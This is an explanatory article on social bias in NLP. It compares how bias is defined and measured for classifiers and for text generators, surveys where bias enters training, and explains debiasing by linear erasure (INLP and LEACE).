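# Bias in Language Understanding and Language Generation: Do Debiasing Methods for Classifiers Work on Text Generators?

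## Classification and text generation, and what bias means in each

Language technology is software that processes human language, such as résumé screeners, spam filters, translation systems and chatbots. Most of it now uses language models, neural networks that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. People wrote that text, and the patterns include associations between social groups and jobs, traits or crimes. Researchers call it social bias when a system's results differ by gender, race, religion, dialect or a similar characteristic without good reason. They call the characteristic a protected attribute. Debiasing is any change to the data, model or output procedure that aims to reduce the bias.

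Many debiasing methods come from work on systems that return a label or a vector, such as a program that predicts a person's occupation from a biography. Most people now use systems that generate text. Whether the older methods work on these systems depends on what each kind of system does and on what "bias" means for each, which is harder to define.

Some papers use "bias" in an unrelated sense, calling a model biased when it exploits a shortcut in its test data. In one standard task, a program must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. It can often guess correctly from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the contradictions used "not" so often. This "hypothesis-only bias" involves no social group, and *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) excludes work on it from a survey of 146 papers on social bias. Methods that reduce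 a model's reliance on such shortcuts are also called debiasing, but their success is not evidence that gender or racial bias can be reduced.

### One sentence, two tasks

An occupation classifier might label the sentence "She has performed heart surgery for twenty years" as "surgeon". It first encodes the sentence as a list of numbers (a vector), such that texts with similar content get similar vectors. It then computes a score for every label on a fixed list, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 using a function called softmax, and returns the most probable label. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built classifiers of this kind from 397,340 online biographies, with a list of 28 occupations that ran from professor to rapper.

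An autoregressive generator, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also starts by encoding the sentence. It then scores every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of the research relies, has about 50,000 of them. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, write the step as

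p(w | context) = exp(e(w) · f(context)) / Σᵥ exp(e(v) · f(context))

Here f(context) is the vector for the text so far, e(w) is the vector for a candidate token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the context vector, the higher its probability. A decoding procedure picks one token, say "Her". The program appends it to the text, encodes the longer text, and scores the vocabulary again to pick the next token, say "patients". It repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping point.

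A single step of text generation uses the same arithmetic as classification, with a very long list of labels. Generation differs because it repeats this step, and each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one. Choosing "Her husband" instead of "Her patients" therefore affects all the text that follows. A hundred steps with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allow more texts than anyone could list or grade in advance.

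The same model can perform both understanding and generation tasks, though older papers often divide models by task, with BERT (a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides) for understanding and GPT-2 for generation. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) points out that BERT can also generate text, though usually less well. The use of generative models for understanding tasks matters more today. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) observes that fairness studies of large language models often use them as classifiers that return a binary label. For example, a chat model that receives a résumé and answers "hire" or "reject" is performing an understanding task.

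*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on both classification and text generation. The models received requests for things like a loan, a visa or a job offer, with the applicant's age, gender and background varied. For classification, the models answered "Yes" or "No", and the researchers recorded the probability of "Yes". For generation, the models summarized each request twice, because the wording changed from run to run. Group differences were clear in the decisions and slight in the summaries. Dividing tasks by model architecture would miss this difference, since the same models did both. "Understanding task" therefore means any task whose output is a label, a score or a choice from a fixed set, and "generation task" means any task whose output is free text.

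### Counting a classifier's errors

When every input has a right answer, researchers can define bias as a model being wrong more often for one group than for another. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) calls this error disparity. It also describes outcome disparity, in which the predictions depart from an ideal distribution. Someone has to choose that ideal by deciding, for example, whether the pronouns a system assigns to computer scientists should match today's workforce or an even split. Error disparity doesn't require this choice, which is probably one reason it is popular.

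Suppose a test set holds the biographies of 100 women and 100 men, all of them surgeons, and a classifier labels 70 of the women and 85 of the men correctly. The true-positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier places in it. De-Arteaga and colleagues write it, and the gap between two groups, as

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap = TPR(women, surgeon) − TPR(men, surgeon) = 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15

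with Y the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the gender. The gap is 15 points to the disadvantage of women. A recruiter who searches for surgeons with this classifier gets 155 of the 200 people, and 45% of them are women, although women made up half the pool.

The simplest classifier in *Bias in Bios*, which represents a biography only by the words that occur in it, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified correctly. Across occupations, the gap between the genders in these rates correlated strongly with the existing gender imbalance (0.85), so the minority gender in an occupation tended to be an even smaller share of the people classified correctly.

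De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test. They removed first names, swapped the gendered words ("she" for "he" and so on), left the rest of each biography alone, and looked for changes in the prediction. The swap changed 5.5% of predictions with the simplest classifier and 12.2% with one based on averaged word vectors. Deleting the gendered words altogether narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. A separate program could still guess the person's gender from the remaining text 68.2% of the time, on data where chance was 50%, because many other words correlate with gender. Much of the later work on debiasing classifiers tries to remove this remaining gender information.

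Equal true-positive rates are one standard of fairness. Demographic parity requires that each group receive a label equally often, and equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Anthis and colleagues note that several such standards cannot all be met at once in realistic conditions. Still, each can be measured by counting, so a developer who reduces a gap from 15 points to 3 can say exactly what has improved.

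### Free text has no error rate

A user might ask a text generator for short biographies of two surgeons, Anna and Thomas. There is no true-positive rate to compute, because no correct biography exists to compare the outputs with. A second run gives two different texts. The bias may also lie in tone or omission. For example, Anna's biography might dwell on her children and leave out her research, even though each sentence is acceptable on its own. The 2021 survey by Sheng and colleagues makes the general point that long, open-ended and partly random output does not fit the classical fairness definitions.

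Anthis and colleagues go further, arguing that group-fairness definitions presuppose a classification and that a general-purpose model serves too many populations and purposes for any such definition to hold across all of them. This seems right for a model as a whole, but it is less of an obstacle for a single deployment. A company whose product drafts reference letters can identify the people concerned and choose something to compare, and the paper recommends evaluation in a specific context.

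When researchers cannot measure bias by errors, they start from harm. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays some groups less favourably, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. The surgeon classifier could cause allocational harm and Anna's biography could cause representational harm, but the two harms do not match the two tasks exactly. A text generator that writes a lukewarm reference letter can also keep someone from getting a job. The literature has not separated the two harms well. Of the 146 papers in the survey, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

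Regard is a common measure of representational harm in generated text. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to rate how a text makes the group it mentions look, as negative, neutral or positive. Sentiment, the older measure, rates the overall mood of the language, and the two ratings can differ. Two sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although its regard is negative. A sentence saying that a man known for his kindness died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard.

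To measure regard, the researchers had GPT-2 continue openings such as "The woman worked as" for six groups, collected human ratings of a sample, and trained a classifier on the ratings. They then applied the classifier to 500 continuations for each group in each of two contexts. The direction of the gender bias depended on the context. Continuations about occupations were more negative for women than for men, while those about how others saw the person were more negative for men. In both contexts, continuations about Black people and gay people were more negative than those about white people and straight people.

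The classifier measured regard only roughly. It was trained on 212 rated texts, and its accuracy of just under 80% comes from a test set of 30, where a single text changes the figure by more than three points. Rating regard is also a language understanding task. Bias scores for generated text often rely on a classifier, which makes errors and may have biases of its own.

Liang and colleagues separate two levels at which a generator can go wrong. Local bias is a difference in the next-token probabilities when only the group in the context changes:

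p(w | context about a man) ≠ p(w | context about a woman)

Global bias is a difference in sentiment or regard between whole passages. The model generates one text from each context, a classifier g rates both texts, and the measure is |g(text 1) − g(text 2)|. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a ___", a model may favour "doctor" over "nurse" because of "man", which is unwanted, or because of "surgery", which reflects knowledge of what the words mean. Good debiasing removes the association with "man" and keeps the one with "surgery".

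### Stereotype scores, and what they cost

Rating whole passages is slow, so much of the evidence on debiasing comes from quicker tests that compare ready-made sentences. The best known is *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020). One item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the target is 50. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) reports scores of 62.65 for GPT-2 and 60.28 for BERT on the gender items.

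*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. It changes the group instead of the trait, pairing "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" with the same sentence about mansions. Its scoring also differs. Comparing the probabilities of the words that differ can favor a word just because it is common, so CrowS-Pairs compares the probability of the rest of the sentence given those words. BERT scored 60.5, again with 50 as the target.

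*StereoSet* and *CrowS-Pairs* are both still in use, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet "foundational". In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked samples of 100 items for misspellings, mismatched groups, stereotypes that nobody holds and similar flaws. They found no such flaws in 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence items, 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items and none of StereoSet's two-sentence items. The title refers to a StereoSet item on "race" that opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon and goes on to exchange students. Because so many items are flawed, a shift of a point or two on either test deserves little weight.

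A deeper limitation is that neither test has the model write anything. The model ranks sentences that crowdworkers wrote, and choosing from a fixed set is closer to an understanding task, even when the model is GPT-2. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that short, isolated pairs do little to capture bias that builds up over a longer text. A lower stereotype score for a generator is evidence about its probabilities, but doesn't show whether the stories it writes have changed.

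A good score can also come cheap. A program that picks options at random scores exactly 50, the ideal. StereoSet guards against this with a second number, the percentage of items in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one ("fish"). The more general safeguard is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

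A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability would show no local bias, but its perplexity would be 50,000. Debiasing methods can have a milder form of this problem. Meade and colleagues found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, so it was unclear whether a method had removed a stereotype or just damaged the model.

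Intrinsic metrics, such as stereotype scores, are computed from a model's vectors or probabilities, while extrinsic metrics, such as the true-positive-rate gap, are computed from the results of a task. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses one of each for the same 28 occupations, measuring which pronouns a model associates with each job and the true-positive-rate gap in a classifier built on that model. The distinction is less clear for chat models. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) explain that sampling thousands of one-word completions and counting the pronouns, which looks extrinsic, gives the same number as reading off the probabilities, which looks intrinsic. They think it more useful to ask how close a test comes to realistic use, and their own tests have models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises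 for learners of English.

### Three questions about transfer

"Does debiasing transfer from classifiers to generators?" can mean three things, and papers that seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different ones.

Method transfer means that a debiasing algorithm devised for classifiers also reduces bias when it is run afresh on a generator. Meade and colleagues test this by applying one set of methods to both BERT and GPT-2. Liang and colleagues rework a method that removes gender from a classifier's vectors so that it acts at every step of text generation. Such extensive changes raise the question of how much of the original method has transferred.

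Model transfer is the question of whether a model that has been debiased stays less biased when a team uses it for another task, perhaps after further training. This is the version of the question that matters to a company that adjusts a model once and then sells it for every purpose.

Score transfer, which involves no debiasing, is whether a bias score from one task predicts bias in another. If it does, an easier test could replace a harder one. Early evidence for it was poor even in tasks that didn't involve free text. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a test on word vectors with bias in finished applications and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, gave ten chat models multiple-choice questions and story openings based on the same scenarios,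 and the two sets of bias scores did not correlate positively.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight current models how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Seven of the eight associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than common ones. When the same models scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities, the surname made almost no difference in most of them. The strength of a model's association was only weakly correlated with how much surnames affected its decisions (r = 0.201), though eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

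Results like these are less surprising under Shah and colleagues' definition, which treats predictive bias as a property of a model in a given application, never of the model alone. The results also leave open whether debiasing methods that work on classifiers work on generators. An algorithm could reduce bias in every classifier and generator it is applied to, even if classifiers' bias scores were useless for telling which generator writes the fairer stories.

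## What surveys say about where bias enters

Whether a debiasing method works on a new kind of system depends partly on which cause of bias it addresses. For example, a correction for careless annotators does not help a model trained without annotators. Shah and colleagues built their framework for predictive bias around this problem. They complained that researchers kept treating the effects of bias without asking where it came from, and that a method proposed for one source often didn't apply to another. Their framework covers supervised prediction, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. Some later surveys apply its categories to chat models, but several of the categories fit those models badly.

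### Four origins in a classifier

Let A be an attribute such as gender, Y the true answer and Ŷ the model's prediction. Shah and colleagues write P for an ideal distribution, Q for the one that actually occurs, and ≁ for "differs from". Outcome disparity and error disparity are then

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Q(ε | A = i) ≁ Q(ε | A = j), with ε = |Y − Ŷ|

The first formula compares predictions with the ideal, and the second compares the errors for two groups. The framework traces both disparities to four points in the building of a classifier. In the formulas below, s marks the source population, whose data the model learned from, and t marks the target population, on which it will be used.

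Label bias means that the labels are wrong in a way that depends on the attribute: Q(Yₛ | Aₛ) ≁ P(Yₛ | Aₛ). In work on hate-speech detection, annotators made more mistakes on social media posts by Black authors because they did not consider the authors' background and norms of speech. A classifier trained on such labels learns these mistakes too.

Selection bias occurs when the people who produced the training data differ from the people the system will serve (Q(Aₛ) ≁ P(Aₜ)). For example, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on have traditionally learned from *Wall Street Journal* articles, written mostly by middle-aged white men, and are most accurate on writing by similar people.

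Overamplification can occur even when the labels and the sample are fine. The model exaggerates a difference in its data, so that Q(Ŷₛ | Aₛ) ≁ Q(Yₛ | Aₛ). In one set of captioned images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women, but standard models trained on the set predicted a woman 63% of the time. One likely reason is that such a model always returns its best guess. When a photo gives no clue to the person's gender, the best guess is "woman", so the model returns "woman" for every such photo, not for 58% of them.

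Semantic bias is found in the vectors that represent words. It arises when the contexts in which words actually occur together differ from an ideal set of contexts. For example, texts mention male doctors and female nurses more often than the reverse, so the vector for "doctor" ends up closer to the one for "he". The population here is words, regardless of who wrote them. Shah and colleagues treat the vectors as a separate origin of bias because developers often download them ready-made, without access to the text used to train them.

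Each origin of bias has its own countermeasures. Researchers counter label bias with statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the labels accordingly. They counter selection bias by resampling or reweighting the data until it matches the target population, and semantic bias by adjusting the vectors, for example by removing the component that carries gender. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped, is listed as a countermeasure for both selection bias and overamplification. The origins are hard to separate in practice. Early programs meant to distinguish post-traumatic stress disorder from depression in social media data mostly picked up differences in the users' age and gender.

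### A list made for text generation

Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, keep these four origins under plainer names (annotations, data, models and input representations) and add a fifth, research design, meaning researchers' choices about what to study. Their main example is the dominance of English. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and about two-thirds of them had no collection of grammatically annotated sentences for a program to learn from. Researchers study English because the data exists, and their work produces more of it. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, also describe supervised models. They use the same five sources and trace them to older racism, sexism and homophobia.

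Sheng and colleagues surveyed bias in text generation, noting that earlier surveys, including the one by Shah and colleagues, had mostly covered understanding tasks. They name five contributors to bias: data, model architecture, decoding, evaluation and deployment.

According to the survey, developers of large generators take text from the web and usually filter out only malformed text and openly offensive words. Even this filter can do harm, because it also removes discussion among marginalised groups who use those words. Evidence on the effect of architecture was limited. One study found more gender bias in larger versions of GPT-2, mostly in a few components, and another found that smaller "distilled" copies of models were more biased than the originals. Decoding is specific to generation, and in the survey's own experiment, bias scores varied with the decoding method.

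Evaluation can favor some kinds of language over others. For example, if perplexity is computed with a model that has seen little African American English, good text in that dialect will score poorly. Deployment adds a feedback loop. People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, so developers get less feedback from them and improve the system less for them.

The survey also adds a third kind of harm, "vulnerability impacts", to the usual two, allocational and representational. These impacts occur when open-ended text makes a group easier to manipulate or hurt, for example by exposing personal data or spreading misinformation. A classifier that can only return one of 28 occupations is much less able to cause this kind of harm.

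Researchers had already used counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on dialogue and translation systems. Sheng and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether data-based methods work as well for open-domain text as in more constrained settings. They were noting a lack of evidence, not reporting that the methods had failed on open-domain text.

Surveys are good at finding such gaps and showing where a field's attention has gone. For *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (2023), Gupta, Venkit and colleagues reviewed 273 papers and found that nearly half concerned gender, 15% concerned race, and more than 90% dealt with English. The ten-year literature review *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) likewise reports narrow, gender-centred conceptions of bias. These findings are a good reason to doubt that a method tested on English pronouns will work for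 caste or disability, but showing that it fails there requires applying the method and measuring the result.

The question about data-based methods was still open years later. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed literature up to May 2025 in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. They call better-balanced training data one of the most direct and effective solutions to bias and name CDA as a primary technique, but their section on limitations describes social bias in web-scale datasets as an open problem. Both claims can be true if CDA works on small datasets and nobody knows how to apply it to a large part of the web.

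### The lists side by side

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns to answer requests, first by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from comparisons between answers or from other rewards. The last column of the table lists the nearest counterpart in a chat model for each origin of bias.

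| Shah and colleagues | Hovy and Prabhumoye | Sheng and colleagues | Counterpart in a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Annotations | No separate entry; human raters appear under evaluation | Example answers, preference ratings, reward models |
| Selection bias | Data | Data | Web corpus and its filters; choice of fine-tuning examples |
| Overamplification | Models | Architecture, decoding | Pretraining, post-training, decoding, compression |
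| Semantic bias | Input representations | No separate entry | The pretrained model itself |
| No entry | Research design | Evaluation, in part | Tests that mostly cover gender and English |
| No entry | No entry | Deployment | Feedback from those who keep using the product |

The two disparities carry over unequally. Error disparity needs a right answer, which a story or a reply usually lacks. Outcome disparity survives if a scoring function takes the place of the label. Yang and colleagues define a model f as fair to groups A and B when

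E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

where X_A and X_B are prompts about the two groups and S turns each response into a number, such as a rating of sentiment. The definition is only as good as S. Average sentiment, for example, could miss what Anna's biography leaves out.

Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) raise a broader objection in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*. They argue that bias mitigation was developed around predictive systems and treats identity as a contaminant to suppress, whereas a text generator often needs to take identity into account. For example, if a parent asks about a child's behaviour, gender affects how distress shows and how readily teachers and clinicians consider autism, so a model that ignores gender may repeat their oversights. This is a fair criticism of much practice, but less so of Shah and colleagues, whose ideal distribution P(Y | A) can differ between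 groups. However, while it is feasible to choose an ideal share of women among predicted surgeons, it is much harder to choose an ideal distribution for advice to a parent.

### Preferences in place of labels

Pretraining needs no annotators because the next word in the text serves as the label. Human judgement comes in later, during reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

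Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, extend label bias to cover both the people who annotate the fine-tuning data and those who give the feedback. According to *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), preference data can misrepresent the population because of who was surveyed, contain too few examples of uncommon responses, and carry annotators' prejudices. The reward model encodes these flaws, and reinforcement learning passes them on to the chat model.

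Bias in preferences is close to label bias, but the match is incomplete. A preference for one biography of Anna over another can't be wrong in the way that a label for someone's occupation can, so the ideal distribution in the formula for label bias has no obvious meaning for preferences. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that the statistical models used to correct annotators assume a single correct label for each item. If applied to preferences, these models could treat a minority's considered view as noise.

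Models can also write or rate training examples. Yang and colleagues describe Self-Instruct, a method that uses GPT-3 to expand a small set of human-written instructions into a large training set. Some developers also replace human feedback with a model's feedback. The biases of the model that wrote or rated the examples then replace those of the human annotators.

Post-training seems to act mostly on bias that is easy to see. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises research in which instruction-tuned models often showed less explicit bias but still showed implicit bias. In one study it cites, models showed little overt prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when only the use of African American English indicated it, particularly after training on human feedback. Dunivin and colleagues note that this kind of training has reduced toxic language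 in prominent evaluations but left scores on tests of identity bias largely unchanged. This may be because raters mark down insults but can't spot differences between groups when they see one answer at a time.

### What a web corpus samples

For programs that learned grammar from the *Wall Street Journal*, both populations in the formula for selection bias could be described. The source was a group of journalists, and the target was whoever wrote the text that the program would process. The source of a web corpus cannot be described as precisely. It consists of people with internet access who write in public, except those whose text the filters remove. The target is anyone who uses the chatbot, for any purpose, so the corpus has no single distribution to match.

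*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines data selection bias as the systematic error that results from the choice of texts for training. The definition leaves out the people who write the texts. This omission matters because a model can serve speakers of a dialect badly if few of them wrote its training data. But for a generator, it matters at least as much whom the texts are about. Yang and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia's articles on US presidents, from which a model may learn that politics is a male occupation. Those articles would be about men however representative their authors were.

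The content of the corpus clearly affects the output. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a sample of Dolma, the public dataset used to pretrain it. Before any post-training, the proportions of women and men that the model associated with occupations closely followed those in the data, but in every occupation, women's share was smaller in the model's output than in the data.

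### Amplification at several stages

The last finding closely fits Shah and colleagues' definition of overamplification, a gap between a model's output and the data it learned from. The kitchen example has one such gap to measure, but a chat model passes through more stages, and each can widen or narrow the gap.

Bias can enter during decoding, when the generator chooses each token. If "woman" has a probability of 58% and the generator samples in proportion to its probabilities, about 58% of its texts will mention a woman, but all of them will if it always picks the most likely token. Bias may also build up over a longer text, and Yang and colleagues warn that most metrics can't capture this because they rate single tokens or paragraphs. After training, compressing a model through quantization, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory, can amplify or suppress social bias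 in unexpected ways, according to *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 benchmarks.

The most detailed evidence concerns post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studies OLMo 3, whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. It compares the pretrained model with the versions released after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and after training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. In 9,600 of these stories, the prompt did not specify the worker's gender, and a separate model inferred it from the text.

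The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as with the pretrained model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the pretrained model wrote about women half the time for an occupation, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share to about 76%. Women appeared more often than they do in the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The stereotypes remained, though, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, while secretaries and nurses were the most likely.

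The fine-tuning data doesn't explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and the 15 occupations, where they appeared, were mostly associated with men. Shah and colleagues define overamplification as a model exaggerating a difference already in the data. Here the model moved in the opposite direction from the data about those occupations, so balancing that data with CDA would not obviously have prevented the shift.

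Two details weaken the result a little. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so its prompt was worded differently, which may explain part of the first and largest jump. The confidence intervals for the three later versions also overlap heavily, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall increase.

In another 9,600 stories, the prompt stated the gender. The pretrained model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men. All three later versions wrote more varied stories about men than the pretrained model did. Stories about women gained less variety than stories about men after the first stage, and after the other two stages they were not significantly more varied than the pretrained model's. None of the four origins of bias describes this well, because the bias lies in how much the stories resemble each other rather than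 in any single story.

### Whether semantic bias is still a separate input

In 2019 the developer of an occupation classifier could download word vectors and debias them separately before training the classifier on them. A text generator has word vectors too, but they are part of the network, and pretraining produces both the vectors and the next-token probabilities from the same text.

Surveys describe where bias enters in different ways. Chu and colleagues still list "embedding bias" alongside training data bias. They also restate group fairness for language models as a condition on vectors, under which "doctor" should be no closer to male words than to female ones. This condition is a weak substitute for examining what the model writes, because tests on word vectors have been poor predictors of bias in finished applications.

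*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) and *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) instead divide bias into intrinsic and extrinsic. *When LLMs Imagine People* defines intrinsic bias as bias that arises in pretraining, from the data and the architecture, and extrinsic bias as bias that arises in fine-tuning or in use for a particular task. Other papers use these words for ways of measuring bias, so a paper that reports a reduction in "intrinsic bias" may be using the term in either sense.

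Dividing bias by stage suits the way companies now build models, and it suggests that where bias enters depends on which stage an organization handles. A hospital that fine-tunes another company's model on its own records is in much the same position as the developer of 2019. It receives the associations ready-made, often without the data behind them, so semantic bias is still an input. For the company that pretrained the model, semantic bias results from the corpus and the training objective. Hovy and Prabhumoye remark that predicting the next word represents the world as it is, not as we would like it to be. Better vectors alone wouldn't change that objective.

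Classifiers and generators also need different debiasing methods. A developer can try to remove gender from an occupation classifier's vectors with little loss in performance, but a generator needs gender information to refer to "my aunt" as "her".

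## What the mathematics of removing an attribute does and does not guarantee

Linear erasure edits a model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, can recover a protected attribute such as gender. Unlike most other debiasing methods, it has been proven to do what it claims for this kind of calculation. Occupation classifiers and text generators both usually end with a linear layer, which does the same calculation, but the proofs don't cover the steps a generator takes after that layer.

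### Removing gender one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts with a set of vectors, for example one per biography, and a gender label for each. A linear classifier learns a list of weights w and, leaving aside a constant, predicts gender from the sign of the score w · x. The score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so the next step removes that part. If w has length 1, the edited vector is

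Px = x − (w · x) w

and its score, w · Px, is 0 for every x. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), for example, the score is 2 and the edited vector is (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The vectors that a classifier scores as 0 form its nullspace, which gives the method its name.

One projection makes this classifier useless, but a new one trained on the edited vectors can often still predict gender, because other directions also carry traces of it. INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender. Multiplying the projections gives a single matrix:

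P = Pₙ … P₂ P₁

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so P removes all n directions at once. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension from the vectors.

To debias a trained classifier, a developer inserts P just before the last layer and retrains only that layer. For this use, Ravfogel and colleagues train the gender classifier in each round on people from one randomly chosen occupation, because gender can remain detectable in the biographies of nurses even when it can't be detected across a whole set of biographies.

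INLP was tested on 393,423 of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. For each of the 28 occupations, there is a gap in true-positive rate between women and men, and the table reports the root mean square of these gaps. The last column gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| Input to the classifier | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
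|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.894, 0.670 |
| Word vectors | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.896, 0.425 |
| BERT vectors | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 | 0.883, 0.470 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Its advantage over editing the text is clearest for word vectors. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, the correlation was still 0.71, but INLP reduced it to 0.425 without removing "she" or "he". Some bias remained in all three classifiers. This is consistent with INLP's design, which is to keep a classifier from using gender. Doing so tends to narrow the gaps but doesn't guarantee that they close.

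### What LEACE adds

INLP's repeated rounds are largely unnecessary. On word vectors, INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds to stop linear classifiers from finding gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and achieved the same result with one projection, along the line from the average male vector to the average female vector. Adding random projections afterwards reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors, so many of its rounds probably do little that is specific to gender.

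Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. Let X be the vectors and Z the group labels. Their theorem shows that the following conditions are equivalent, so an edit that meets one of them meets them all:

1. Every group has the same average vector: E[X | Z = i] = E[X].
2. No component of X has any covariance with Z.
3. No linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
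4. Every linear function of X has the same average in every group.

A loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that a model is trained to minimise. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average penalty on a group is at least as high as it would be if every member had the group's average vector. If the groups have the same average vector, the predictor can't get a lower average penalty by using the vectors than by ignoring them.

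Many edits meet these conditions, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. It has a closed form, meaning that a program can compute it directly instead of searching for it:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X])

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the part that correlates with the attribute.

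The rescaling matters when features overlap. Suppose the first number in a vector is +1 for a medical text and −1 for any other. The second is the first plus 1 if the text is about a woman, or minus 1 if it is about a man. Half the medical texts and half the others are about women. An orthogonal projection, like INLP's, sets the second number to 0, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first number, for a mean squared change of 1. Both methods make the average vector the same for women and men, but only LEACE keeps the medical information in both numbers.

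To remove information about parts of speech from BERT's vectors, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some linear information behind, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

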